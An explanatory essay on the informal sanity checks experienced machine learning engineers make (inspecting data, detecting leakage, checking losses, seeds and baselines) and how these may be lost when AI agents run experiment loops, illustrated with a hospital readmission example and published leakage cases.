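# Which informal checks are lost when AI agents do machine learning engineering

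## What does machine learning engineering involve besides writing code?

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs from examples. To separate spam from ordinary mail, a programmer collects thousands of labeled messages instead of writing rules, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs come close to the labels. Machine learning engineering is the work around that procedure. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it as turning a dataset and an objective into a working solution, including data inspection, model selection, the design of validation, debugging and the allocation of computing time. All of these involve code, but much of the work is examining data and results and deciding whether to trust them.

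Much of that looking consists of informal checks, which are tests or inspections that practitioners make out of habit or suspicion, without any instruction or program requiring them. Until recently only people did machine learning engineering, and they brought these habits with them. Now agents do it too. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, writing and running code and using the results to choose its next step. Agents have become good at the work that benchmarks measure. On MLE-bench, a collection of 75 past data science competitions, the best system won a medal in 17% of the competitions in late 2024 and in over 60% in early 2026, according to Jin and colleagues. But a medal depends on the final score, and informal checks mostly concern whether a score can be trusted.

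### One project, from table to score

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will return within 30 days of going home, and an engineer receives a table with one row for each of 50,000 stays. The columns give the patient's age, diagnosis, length of stay and earlier admissions. The last column records whether the patient came back, which happened after 12 percent of stays.

A flexible model can memorise the examples used to fit it, so its success on them proves little. The engineer therefore splits the table into three sets. The engineer fits models on the training set (35,000 rows here), chooses between them using the validation set (7,500 rows), and uses the test set (the remaining 7,500 rows) only once, at the end, to estimate how well the chosen model will do on new patients. That estimate is valid only if there is no leakage, which means building or choosing a model with information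 that would not be available when someone applies it to new cases.

Even dividing the data takes thought. If one patient's three stays land in different sets, the model can score well by recognising the patient, so the engineer keeps all of a patient's stays in the same set. Agents can do this kind of reasoning. Jin and colleagues show an agent's solution to a competition about predicting whether online comments break a community's rules. The test data contained rules absent from the training data, so the agent's code held out one rule at a time to validate the model on rules it hadn't seen.

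The engineer then chooses a metric, the number used to compare models. She picks the AUC, which is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who returned than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Accuracy would be a poor choice, because a program that always predicts "will not return" is right 88% of the time. A new method also needs a baseline, a simple or existing method whose score it must beat. Here the baseline is a standard statistical formula that uses three columns and reaches an AUC of 0.66.

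The engineer then trains a small neural network. For each patient, the network outputs a probability *p* of return. The penalty is −log *p* if the patient came back and −log(1 − *p*) if not, so a confident wrong answer gets a large penalty. The average penalty is called the loss. Training passes through the data repeatedly, adjusting the network's numbers to lower the loss. The loss curve plots the loss after each pass, and engineers usually draw one for the training set and one for the validation set. If the training curve keeps falling while the validation curve turns upward, the network has started to memorise the training set.

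Training also involves chance, because the network's starting values and the order of the examples are random. A number called the seed fixes both. Five runs with five seeds give validation AUCs between 0.701 and 0.709, so a change that raises the AUC by 0.003 on one seed may not be a real improvement. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 machine learning engineers for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, and three mentioned forgotten seeds in training runs spread over several machines.

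At the end the engineer runs the chosen network on the test set, gets 0.70, and reports "0.70 against a baseline of 0.66". A reader can tell very little from that line about whether the work was done correctly. Ordinary software comes with tests that pass or fail, but Jin and colleagues write that a machine learning solution "has no test oracle". Its quality is measured by a metric on unseen data, and engineers can only estimate that value. A faulty program can still produce a respectable number. One engineer told Shankar and colleagues about a change with two variables swapped in the code that makes altered copies of training examples. Training accuracy was high and nothing crashed. A colleague happened to spot the swap in code review, and the engineer thought it would otherwise have come to light only through "someone just curiously reading the code".

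At all four stages the interviewers describe (data preparation, experimentation, evaluation and deployment, and monitoring and response), people did a great deal by hand and in teams. The interviewers found deploying and monitoring models harder to automate than experimentation, though they had expected the reverse.

### Know-how that instructions leave out

The colleague who reads code out of curiosity has tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people use but have not written down, or cannot fully write down. The idea comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), "There are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to explain how, and may believe a wrong explanation. Textbooks list symptoms, but medical students learn to recognise a disease at the bedside. Polanyi argued that teaching a skill in words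 works only as far as the pupil's own intelligent effort bridges the gap between the words and the act. Similarly, a written prompt such as "Look for anything odd in the data" helps a reader who already has some sense of what odd data look like.

In 1971 the sociologist Harry Collins located seven British laboratories that had built, or were building, the TEA laser, a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced the year before. Collins reported in *The TEA Set* (1974) that nobody he spoke to had made one work from written sources alone, although several had tried and the literature was considerable. The successful builders had visited a laboratory with a working laser, telephoned it, or taken on someone who had worked there. Collins described one obstacle in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). A builder with only a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench,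 which made the wire to the top electrode too long. The wire's inductance (its resistance to sudden changes of current) was then too high, and the laser did not work. Builders who had seen a working model made a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

Written information could also make the work seem to need more precision than it did. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that they had to be machined very exactly, and a laboratory that received them found the job impossible. Another British group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American group built one using lengths of aluminium banister rail as electrodes.

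Collins came to think that the term "tacit knowledge" covers different things, some of which people could write down. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) defines it to include both what people cannot put into words and what they simply have not. One of its categories is "mismatched salience", where the expert does not realise that the learner needs telling, and the learner does not know what to ask. Collins's later *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* calls knowledge "relational" if it is tacit "for no deep reason" and people can spell it out a bit at a time. He put much of the laser builders' knowledge in this category. He separated it from bodily skills such as cycling and from collective knowledge, which depends on taking part in a society. An example of collective knowledge is a baker's judgement of how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable. Collins could foresee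 no way of making such judgement explicit.

Some of the engineer's habits seem easier than others to turn into instructions for an agent. Anyone can add the line "Compare the number of rows before and after you merge two tables" once someone has realized it is needed. The judgement that a gain of 0.04 is too large for a small change is harder to hand over, because the right threshold depends on the data, the change and what similar changes have done before. The interviews by Shankar and colleagues include possible examples of this kind of judgement. One engineer said of automatic data alerts that "no one knows how to set those predicate values", meaning the levels at which an alert should fire. Another team had newcomers shadow a colleague on call "until they know the patterns".

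This division is somewhat less clear for language models. Training on an enormous amount of text and code may well give them habits that no single document sets out, so we have to observe an agent to find out whether it lacks a habit that nobody wrote down.

The laser comparison also makes machine learning look easier to check than it is. A working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke, so a builder who lacked some piece of know-how found out at once. Collins found the opposite among physicists building early gravitational-wave detectors, who could not tell whether a detector worked because they disagreed about whether it should detect anything. The readmission model is more like the detector, because nobody knows what AUC the hospital's data can support, and so an AUC of 0.75 that results from a mistake looks the same as a correct one.

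### The same project in an agent's loop

To give the readmission project to an agent, someone has to supply a harness, the software around the model that provides tools, files, memory and a work procedure. The procedure can be short. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had one agent design an image-recognition model over roughly ten weeks and a hundred experiments. In the procedure they published, the agent reads its research log, proposes a single change with a reason, edits the code, records the plan and submits a run. When the run ends, it extracts the main metric from the training log and records the result with a short interpretation. If the metric beats the best so far, the agent keeps the change; otherwise it reverts the code. The researchers intervened to change the brief, the tools or the benchmark, but left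 the interpretation of results to the agent.

A simpler version made the idea famous in March 2026. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, built "autoresearch", in which an agent may edit one file, tries to improve one metric and has a fixed time for each run. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in two days the agent ran 700 experiments on training a small language model and found 20 improvements. According to Data Science Dojo, all output from each run goes to a log file, and the agent extracts two numbers from it, the validation score and the peak memory use.

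The table below shows such a loop for the readmission project. The last column lists what an engineer doing the same step by hand would probably also have seen.

| Step | What the loop supplies | What the engineer would also have seen |
|---|---|---|
| Read the task | The description, the column names, the metric | Rows of the table, with their blanks, duplicates and impossible ages |
| Propose a change | The log of earlier ideas and scores | An analyst's account of how ward staff fill in a column |
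| Write code | The training script | A colleague's puzzled questions about the script |
| Run it | A signal that the run has ended | The loss curve taking shape, the warnings, a run that finishes oddly fast |
| Read the score | The validation AUC | Particular patients whom the model ranked badly, or suspiciously well |
| Keep or discard | The new AUC and the best so far | The spread between seeds, and a memory of what such changes usually gain |

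The last step can keep a change that improved the score only by chance. Suppose that none of a hundred changes has any effect, and that chance alone moves the validation AUC with a standard deviation of 0.003. The best of the hundred runs will still score about 2.5 standard deviations, or 0.0075, above the average run, and the rule will keep it. A fresh test exposes such luck. Karpathy ran one when he applied his 20 changes to a larger model, which then trained 11% faster, so those gains were not just noise.

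*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the success of this kind of loop to a signal that is "scalar and unambiguous": the validation loss either fell or it did not. The comparison is unambiguous, but the reason the loss fell can remain unclear, and an engineer would look for that reason in the right-hand column of the table.

The agent is free to look there too. The harness of Safdar and Saadeldin stored the metrics from every pass through the data, and they expected the agent to consult the training curves when a result was ambiguous. But a large, clean gain is not ambiguous, and it is the result an experienced engineer would most want to investigate. Other systems return more by default. In *AutoSFT* (2026), which searches for better training data, each round returns the benchmark scores, the individual examples that failed, a record of how training went and a comparison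 with earlier rounds. Whoever builds the harness therefore chooses how much to show the agent by default, and also how much a person sees. The agent in *Agentic-imodels* (2026) keeps a table with each model's name, basic idea and metrics, and its prompt instructs it not to pause to ask the human whether to continue.

### How a check disappears

One informal check on the readmission table is to read a few dozen rows to learn when each column gets its value. For example, clerks might fill in the date of a follow-up appointment only for patients who have already come back. A model that uses this column will score very well on the test set but be useless on the day a patient goes home, because the column will still be empty.

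The check is lost if the agent works from the column names and never opens the rows. It is also effectively lost if the agent prints the rows, notes in its log that the dates look strange, and trains on the column anyway because the AUC went up. An instruction to look at the rows might fix the first problem, but it would do little about the second.

The remaining way to lose this check does not depend on a lapse by the agent. The engineer who once cleaned this table by hand would have come across the appointment dates while doing something else and asked the clerks about them. Now that engineer receives a summary that includes an AUC. Even if the agent reads every row carefully, the hospital has one chance to notice the column instead of two, and the person who signs off the model can't tell from the summary whether anyone looked.

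## Which checks do experienced practitioners make without being told?

Reading a few dozen rows of the table is one of more than a dozen informal checks that experienced practitioners describe. The fullest account is *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (Karpathy, 2019), a blog post by Andrej Karpathy, who later built autoresearch. He sets out the routine he follows on every new problem and remarks that people don't often document it. He follows it because neural networks fail silently. For example, an engineer might enlarge a collection of road-sign photographs by adding a mirror image of each, but forget that a mirrored "turn left" sign now needs the label "turn right". The program doesn't crash, and the network may even learn to recognise mirrored photographs and reverse its answer for them, so it performs only slightly worse than it should.

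In *Do a sanity check on your experiments* (Reiter, 2025), Ehud Reiter, a researcher in language technology, advises spending an hour or two looking for anything strange in randomly chosen data, model outputs and evaluation results. He accepts that this will miss some problems, because most academics don't have time for an exhaustive search.

The best source on what engineers do at work is still the interview study by Shankar and colleagues. They interviewed 18 engineers for about an hour each in 2021 and 2022. Each engineer was responsible for a model in regular use, and the group was split evenly among small, medium-sized and large companies. All had at least five years' experience, half had more than ten, and 16 were in the United States. Six of the engineers had developed what the researchers call a sense of paranoia about evaluating models, after chasing one peculiar bug after another.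 An earlier write-up, *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2022), has more detail about the bugs.

### Before training

Before writing any neural network code, Karpathy spends hours scanning thousands of examples. He once found duplicates this way, and another time he found corrupted images and labels. He also pays attention to how he classifies each example himself. If he needs the whole image to decide, a model that sees only small patches will probably struggle. He then writes short scripts to sort the examples by any property he can think of and looks at the extremes, which almost always reveal a bug in the data or in the code that prepares them. In the hospital's table, sorting by length of stay might turn up a patient who stayed for minus three days because a clerk swapped the admission and discharge dates.

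An hour spent reading the data can save months of work. One of Reiter's PhD students was thinking of entering a shared task, in which research groups compete on the same data. She read some of the training data, found that much of it made no sense and showed it to Reiter, who agreed that entering wasn't worth her time. A colleague of Reiter's found that many annotations in a respected 2017 dataset were wrong and asked him how to let other users know, but Reiter couldn't think of a reliable way. So a dataset's good reputation is a poor reason to skip reading it, since earlier users may have found faults and had no reliable way to tell others.

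Looking for duplicates takes less work. A program can count identical rows in seconds, but the engineer also has to think about rows that differ and still describe the same case, such as one patient's separate hospital stays. One line of code can count the patient identifiers that appear in more than one data split, and the count should be zero.

Counting won't catch the follow-up appointment dates, which clerks filled in only for patients who had already come back. The engineer has to ask when each column gets its value. Ghani, Walsh and Wang (2020) write in *Top 10 ways your Machine Learning models may have leakage* that the most common leaks they have met in real projects come from timing. Some are hard to see because an event may happen before the moment of prediction but reach the database a week, a month or a year later. The historical table then contains the value, with a date that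 looks harmless, but the field will be blank when the deployed model makes its prediction. The choice of rows can leak too, for instance if the training set includes only people who went on to receive a social service in the next three months.

A column can also be available in time and still be worthless. LeDataSciFi's *Data Leakage Defined*, a page of course material, describes a lender that wants to predict which borrowers will default. The lender's table records which employee last spoke to each customer. Some of those employees are specialists whom the lender assigns when it already suspects a loan is in trouble, so the column predicts default well only because it reflects that suspicion. The engineer therefore has to ask why a column has its values as well as when they were recorded, and usually only someone who works with the records can answer.

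The engineers whom Shankar and colleagues (2022) interviewed valued advice from domain experts but found it tedious to anticipate every form of leakage during experimentation. One said that the team sometimes looked for leaks only afterwards, in code review. Teams typically discovered a leak after deployment, once the model had made several wrong predictions. One engineer had trained a model as though the true outcome of each prediction were known immediately, when it actually arrived later. Another team had trained an embedding model, which turns items such as words into lists of numbers, on the same data as the model that used those numbers. The resulting system did somewhat worse in production than expected but didn't break, so a leak like this could easily go unnoticed.

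### At the start of training

Karpathy checks that the first loss the program prints is close to the loss that guessing would produce, since a network that hasn't learned anything should do about as well as guessing. The engineer can calculate this value. For example, a network that sorts images into ten classes should give each class a probability of about 1/10 before training, so the loss should be about −ln(1/10) ≈ 2.303, whichever class is correct.

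The check takes seconds, and the size of a discrepancy is often a clue to its cause. A first loss of 6.9 is ln 1000, which suggests the network still has the thousand outputs of an older model the engineer copied. A first loss of 0.23 is a tenth of the right value, so the code may contain an extra division by ten. A first loss of 15 means the untrained network is already confident and mostly wrong, perhaps because its starting weights or its inputs are far too large.

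When the ten classes are equally common, 2.303 is also the lowest average loss a model can reach without using its inputs. This minimum is lower when some classes are more common than others. In the readmission table, a network that gives every patient a probability of 0.5 has a loss of ln 2 = 0.693. If it gives every patient the true overall rate of 0.12, its loss is −0.12 ln 0.12 − 0.88 ln 0.88 = 0.367. Karpathy recommends initializing the network's last layer so that training starts at the lower loss. Otherwise, the loss drops steeply at first only because the network is learning how common readmission is. If the loss later settles near 0.367, the network has learned almost nothing about individual patients.

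Next Karpathy takes a single batch of a few examples, as few as two, and trains until the loss reaches the lowest possible value, usually zero. Any network of reasonable size can memorise two examples. If it can't, the code or its settings are probably at fault. For example, one layer may never change, or the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) may be far too small. In RenkuLab's *Sanity check not working*, a user reports this happening in a course exercise. The loss should have fallen to roughly zero, but after 100 passes through the tiny dataset it was 2.249, and the network was getting 20% of the answers right. Someone who knows that guessing evenly among ten classes gives a loss of ln 10, or about 2.303, can see that the network is still more or less guessing.

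However, this test is a poor check of the data. A lecturer on MIT OpenCourseWare reminds students that a deep network can fit even random labels, so a network trained on the mislabeled road signs would still pass.

Two further tests remove information on purpose and check that the model performs worse. In the first, Karpathy sets every input to zero and trains as usual. All patients then have identical inputs, so the readmission network can do no better than a loss of 0.367 and an AUC of 0.5. If it does no better than that with the real inputs, it isn't learning anything from them.

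In the second test, which is not in Karpathy's recipe, the engineer randomly shuffles the 50,000 outcomes before any other processing, leaves the inputs unchanged, and runs the whole procedure. The inputs can no longer predict the outcome, so the validation AUC should be close to 0.5. With 7,500 validation rows, about 900 of them readmissions, its standard deviation from chance is about 0.01. The training loss may still fall a long way because the model can memorise the training rows, so only the validation score matters here. An AUC of 0.56 would mean that information about the validation outcomes had reached the model. Ghani and colleagues list a likely cause, which is using the whole dataset to choose the columns. If an engineer keeps the fifty of several thousand diagnosis codes that best match readmission across all rows, those fifty will match it in the validation rows too, even when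 the outcomes are random.

Neither test would expose the appointment dates. Blanking removes that column along with all the others, and shuffling breaks its connection with the outcome.

Karpathy also describes a test for code that processes many examples at once. A wrong command for rearranging the data can mix one example's numbers with another's, and the network usually trains anyway because it learns to ignore data from the other examples. To find the fault, he replaces the loss with a trivial one, such as the sum of the outputs for the fifth example. He then computes the gradient, which measures how much that sum would change if each input changed slightly. Only the fifth example's inputs should have any effect. The same method shows whether a model that predicts the next word is accidentally given that word as input.

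### While the model trains

Stored data usually go through several steps before they reach the model, such as cropping pictures, rescaling numbers or cutting text into pieces. Any of these steps can introduce errors that an engineer won't find by reading the raw files. Karpathy therefore checks the data on the line of code just before the model receives them, turning the numbers back into pictures or text with their labels. He calls this the only "source of truth" and says it has saved him more times than he can count.

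Most of the bugs that engineers described in interviews with Shankar and colleagues were one-offs, though some came up more than once, such as flipped labels, which four engineers mentioned. One engineer had forgotten to remove special characters such as apostrophes from the text for a language model. Another found that the value used to fill gaps in the data had become corrupted. In a third case, half the entries in one feature had been missing for a long time. Nobody would think to write a separate test for each of these beforehand, but all three would be fairly easy to spot in a printout of what the model receives. Drawing a few of the altered training examples beside their labels might also have exposed the swapped variables that a colleague found by chance in code review.

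Besides the onset of memorisation, loss curves can reveal a very high or very low learning rate by how much they jitter. Karpathy also plots the model's predictions for one fixed batch of test examples during training, and judges from how much they wobble whether the network is having trouble learning. Reading these plots takes practice, and even skilled people get it wrong. He writes that people often stop a run because the validation loss seems to have levelled off, though networks can keep improving for a surprisingly long time. He once accidentally left a model running over the winter break and came back to a state-of-the-art result.

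Sample outputs are worth reading because averages hide a lot of detail. For the readmission network, the engineer might print a list of the 20 patients with the highest predicted risk and ask whether a nurse would find it plausible. For a program that writes summaries, she would read 20 summaries. This takes less than an hour, and she needs no reason to do it other than having new outputs.

### After the score arrives

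Practitioners first compare their model with a trivial one. Karpathy builds a model so simple that he could hardly have got it wrong, such as a linear classifier, and expects the real one to beat it. He also measures how well a person does where he can, and otherwise suggests having people label the test data twice and scoring one set of labels against the other. These figures give the engineer a range for judging the real model's score. A network that scores 0.66, the same as the hospital's three-column formula, is either broken or unnecessary. A score far above every earlier result is suspicious, and LeDataSciFi calls this comparison with the best known performance a "smell test" for leakage.

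Practitioners then examine the model's errors. Six of the engineers Shankar and colleagues interviewed diagnosed bugs by splitting the data into groups of customers or cases and looking for the groups where the model did badly. At one company, three people met every week to go through a queue of failed predictions. An engineer can also check which columns the model relies on most. If the AUC drops from 0.75 to 0.70 when she removes the appointment date, she has a good reason to call the clerks about it. Ghani and colleagues point out that a column that restates the outcome is easy to catch, because it makes the model perfect. A column that only approximates the outcome is harder to catch, because the modest improvement it produces looks like the result of good work.

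Repeating the run with new seeds shows whether a small gain is luck, but each seed requires a full run. Karpathy's advice to use a fixed seed is for debugging, when the engineer wants two runs of the same code to give the same result.

An engineer who has changed several things at once can remove them one at a time to learn which of them mattered. Karpathy prefers to add one thing at a time and check that each brings the improvement he expected. But experienced engineers don't always investigate a success. Four of the interviewed engineers talked about getting a good result first and reasoning afterwards about why it worked. One of them told Shankar and colleagues that people commonly try everything and then "backfit some nice-sounding explanation", and that the most productive colleague on the team was the one who ran experiments fastest.

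Reiter thinks practitioners should be suspicious of very large successes. When a student recently showed him a simple model that had reached 100% accuracy on a difficult task, he replied that the cause was probably data contamination, meaning that the model had had access to the test answers. Following up such a suspicion may take a day. Other odd scores deserve the same suspicion. While repeating published experiments, Reiter and his collaborators noticed that two systems had identical scores, which seemed unlikely. The cause was a bug in the code that prepared the systems' outputs for evaluation.

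Finally, an engineer can show the work to someone else. The interviewees had a low opinion of formal code review, which mostly covered code going into production rather than experiments. One said that "people might catch some minor errors". Yet the swapped variables were discovered in a review. People who never see the code also help. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, held seven focus groups with 37 people at six organisations, mainly in banking, finance and online retail. "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool," said one participant, explaining that they got in touch whenever they saw an unexpected output.

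### Fixed answers and expectations

Some of these are recipe checks, which have the same right answer for every project of a given type and which a newcomer can carry out from written instructions. For example, the first loss for ten classes should be about 2.303, the loss on two memorised examples should be about zero, and no patient should appear in two sets. Others, such as reading through the 20 riskiest patients, are expectation checks, which work only if someone already has an idea of what the result should look like.

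Chen, Zhu and Faust (2026), in *Debugging as Evidence-Driven Reasoning*, interviewed nine people who write code to process data, and found that debugging often started when a result differed from what the person had expected. One analyst's query returned 200 users when there should have been 207. The program had reported no errors, and 200 was a believable number of users. The analyst traced the missing seven to a systematic error in how the system assigned users to marketing channels. A rule to count the users would not have been enough to catch this, because someone who knew the business had to supply the expected figure of 207.

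Teams can write down some of their expectations as automatic rules, and teams in two of the focus groups that Leest and colleagues held had done so. One team knew that about 5% of cases should be positive and would treat a jump to 20% as a clear sign of a problem. But in five of the seven groups, the standard for a correct output remained partly in people's heads. One participant's team took several months to notice that a filter was discarding a quarter of its data. Counting rows before and after the filter would have shown the loss at once, if someone had known roughly how many rows should remain.

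Often the expectation isn't precise enough to write down. Another of Chen and colleagues' interviewees had only "a rough idea of what the numbers should be", which was enough to notice something outrageous but not to set a threshold. Even when rules are written down, Shankar and colleagues report that after the engineer who chose the limits for each column leaves, the next one has trouble interpreting them. People who inherit a system may also have no expectations for it. An engineer in charge of some old, poorly documented models said, "I don't have great expectations for what they should be doing."

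The recipe checks mostly come at the start of training and test the code, while expectation checks mostly concern the data and the results. Neither kind can replace the other. If an engineer left the appointment dates in the readmission table, the network could still pass every recipe check. It would start at the right loss, memorise its small batch, fail, as it should, on shuffled labels, beat the baseline and give steady scores across seeds.

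### How often do people make these checks?

The evidence on this is thin. Karpathy and Reiter each describe their own practice and recommend it to others, which suggests that many people don't already follow it. Reiter warns against the temptation to download a dataset, build an automatic pipeline and work on the score without looking at the data. The written sources also aren't independent. The lecturer on MIT OpenCourseWare took many practical tips from Karpathy's posts and others from lab members.

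The interview studies don't measure how common these checks are. Shankar and colleagues asked engineers open questions about how they work, so their numbers show only how many people brought up a subject. An engineer who never mentioned loss curves may read them every day. Chen and colleagues say they were not estimating prevalence, and they recruited their nine participants by convenience. All these studies rely on what people remember and choose to tell.

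Project documents probably would not settle the matter either. Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues (2025), in *Talking About the Assumption in the Room*, interviewed 22 practitioners about the assumptions behind their models and found that people recorded them vaguely and often dealt with them only in reaction to events. If practitioners record even their assumptions vaguely, they usually won't record a ten-minute look at some rows. Comparing agents against these checks therefore means comparing them with good practice, and nobody has measured how far the average engineer falls short of it.

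The costs in the table are rough ones for a project the size of the readmission model.

| Check | Cost | What it can reveal | Usual prompt | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read raw examples | Hours | Corrupt entries, wrong labels | A new dataset | Expectation |
| Look for duplicates | Minutes | The same case in training and test sets | A new dataset or split | Recipe |
| Ask when and why each column got its value | A talk with whoever keeps the records | Columns that depend on the outcome | A new or oddly useful column | Expectation |
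| Compare the first loss with guessing | Seconds | Wrong number of outputs, bad starting values | The first run | Recipe |
| Fit one small batch | Minutes | Layers that don't learn, wrong learning rate | New model code | Recipe |
| Blank the inputs | One run | A network that ignores its inputs | New model code | Recipe |
| Shuffle the labels | One run | Preparation steps that use validation outcomes | A new pipeline | Recipe |
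| Trace which inputs affect an output | Minutes | Mixing between examples | Code that rearranges data | Recipe |
| View the data as the model receives them | Minutes | Faulty cropping, scaling or labeling | A change in data preparation | Expectation |
| Read the loss curves | Minutes per run | Memorisation, wrong learning rate | Every run | Partly each |
| Read sample outputs | Up to an hour | Nonsense behind a good average | New outputs | Expectation |
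| Compare with a trivial baseline | One short run | A model that adds nothing | The first real score | Recipe |
| Inspect errors and strongest columns | Hours | Weak groups, leaked columns | A new score or a complaint | Expectation |
| Repeat with new seeds | One run per seed | Luck | A small gain | Recipe |
| Remove components one at a time | One run per component | Credit given to the wrong change | Several changes at once | Recipe |
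| Treat a large gain as a probable bug | Up to a day | Leakage, faulty scoring | A surprising score | Expectation |
| Show a colleague | An hour of someone's time | Faults the author no longer notices | Doubt, or a scheduled review | Expectation |

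## What went wrong when human researchers skipped these checks?

Nobody has measured how often people make these checks, but researchers have documented many published results that were wrong, often for reasons one of the checks could have revealed. Most of these cases involve leakage in scientific papers that use a model's score as evidence for a claim about the world, such as that certain genes predict a disease. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) divides leakage into eight types. On Princeton University's website *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan also keep a running list of reviews that found leakage. The table applies each type to the readmission project and names one affected field from the list. A feature is any input the model uses, such as a column.

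| Type of leakage | In the readmission project | A field where a review found it |
|---|---|---|
| No separate test set | Scoring the network on the patients who trained it | Family relations, 15 of 15 papers |
| Preparing training and test data together | Filling blanks with values calculated from all 50,000 rows | Bioinformatics, 6 papers |
| Choosing features on all the data | Keeping the diagnosis codes that best match readmission in every row | Genomics, 23 of 41 papers |
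| Duplicates | The same stay in the training and test sets | Toxicology, 1 paper |
| Illegitimate features | The follow-up appointment date | Sustainable energy, 1 paper |
| Temporal leakage | Training on this year's stays and testing on last year's | Software engineering, 11 of 58 papers |
| Dependent cases | One patient's stays in both sets | Satellite imaging, 17 of 17 papers |
| Sampling bias | Testing at one hospital and claiming the result for all hospitals | Ecology, 3 papers |

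One study that Kapoor and Narayanan mention used an illegitimate feature to predict high blood pressure: whether the patient was already taking drugs for it.

In May 2024 the list reached 648 papers in 30 fields, drawn from 41 reviews. Kapoor and Narayanan treat their survey as a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read only the papers and not the code. Twenty of the reviews state how many papers they examined, and together they found problems in 560 of 1,014, or 55%. The share in individual reviews ranges from 15%, in one neuroimaging review, to 100%. These figures don't give an error rate for science as a whole, because people tend to review a field when they already suspect trouble, and one review in law accounts for 156 of the 560 papers.

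### The civil-war papers

A leak doesn't always change a paper's conclusion. Kapoor and Narayanan reanalysed research on predicting civil war from facts about a country, such as its GDP, to see whether leaks had changed the conclusions. Several papers had reported that complex models, including random forests (which combine the predictions of many decision trees), did far better than logistic regression. Logistic regression is a decades-old method that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

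Twelve papers matched the search and came with complete code and data. Four had errors, and they were the only four that claimed complex models were better. All four appeared in top-ten journals of political science and international relations. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022), an earlier version of the study, gives the details in an appendix.

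In a 2016 paper, Muchlinski and colleagues used a random forest to predict war or peace. More than 95% of the values in their test set were missing, which they didn't report, and 70 of their 90 variables had no test values at all. They filled the gaps with a program that estimates missing values from the values that are present. They ran it on the training and test data together and included the outcome as one of its inputs. The program therefore filled the blanks in war cases with values typical of wars, and the random forest could infer the outcome from those values.

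The effect is clear in one important variable, the share of agricultural exports in a country's GDP. In the original data, the values for war and peace overlapped considerably. The filled-in values didn't overlap at all, and those for peace fell within a narrow band. A random forest can learn such a band, but logistic regression can't, because its prediction can only rise or only fall as an input increases. The leak therefore favoured the complex model.

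Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) and Wang (2019) then reused the filled-in data that Muchlinski and colleagues had released, so their data had the same leak. Kaufman and colleagues (2019) made a different mistake by including columns that restated the outcome, such as the estimated length of the war, which was blank unless a war had started.

The table compares the best complex model in each paper with the best logistic regression, before and after correction. The scores are AUCs, except in the last row, which gives accuracy.

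| Paper | Complex model, reported | Logistic regression, reported | Complex model, corrected | Logistic regression, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Wang | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Kaufman and colleagues | 0.990 | 0.987 | 0.974 | 0.972 |

After correction, the models have only tiny advantages over logistic regression, and even those are doubtful. When Kapoor and Narayanan tested Wang's models on later years instead of a random mix of years, logistic regression did better, 0.80 to 0.77. Kaufman and colleagues had compared their models with a rule that always predicts peace, which is right 86.1% of the time. A rule that predicts whatever happened the year before is right 97.5% of the time, and none of the corrected models beat it.

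Several of the informal checks could have caught these errors. Opening the 2016 test set would have shown that it was nearly empty, and anyone who went through the columns one by one would have questioned the one for the length of the war. Shuffling the outcomes before filling the gaps would probably have exposed the other leak, because the program would have written the shuffled outcomes into the test data too.

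### How random numbers can predict anything

*The Elements of Statistical Learning* (2009), a standard textbook by Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman, shows how choosing features too early can make pure noise look informative. Its example has 50 cases, split equally between two classes, and 5,000 features of random numbers, so any method will be wrong about 50% of the time on new cases. The analyst first picks the 100 features that correlate most strongly with the class. She then estimates the error by cross-validation, for example by dividing the cases into ten groups, training on nine and testing on the tenth, and repeating until each group has been the test group once. The estimated error is about 3%.

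If the classes are labeled +1 and −1 and every feature is rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a feature's correlation with the class is the average, over all 50 cases, of its value times the class label. For a random feature, this average varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√50, or 0.14. About 2% of random features will therefore have a correlation above 0.33 or below −0.33. The analyst keeps these features, about 100 out of 5,000, and the size of their correlations averages about 0.37.

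Now take a case from the test group. It was one of the 50 when the analyst computed the correlations, so on average it contributes as much to that 0.37 as any other case does. Reverse the sign of the features with negative correlations, and add up this case's 100 values. The expected total is 100 × 0.37 = 37 if the case is in class +1 and −37 if it is in class −1. Chance moves the total by a standard deviation of only about √100 = 10, so its sign nearly always gives the class away. The model never trained on this case, but the case had already helped to choose the features. (The textbook's classifier copies the class of the most similar training case, which uses the information less efficiently and leaves an error of about 3%.)

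The fix is to choose the 100 features again in each round, using only the 45 training cases. The test case then doesn't influence the choice, so its expected total is 0 whichever class it belongs to, and the estimated error returns to about 50%.

Stanford University's course notes page *K-fold cross-validation* describes a version with 200 people and 1,000 random genes, in which the analyst keeps 20 of the genes. The notes also give the false error as 3%, but the same calculation gives an expected total of about 3.8 with a standard deviation of about 4.5, which means an error of roughly 20%. The notes may repeat the textbook's figure.

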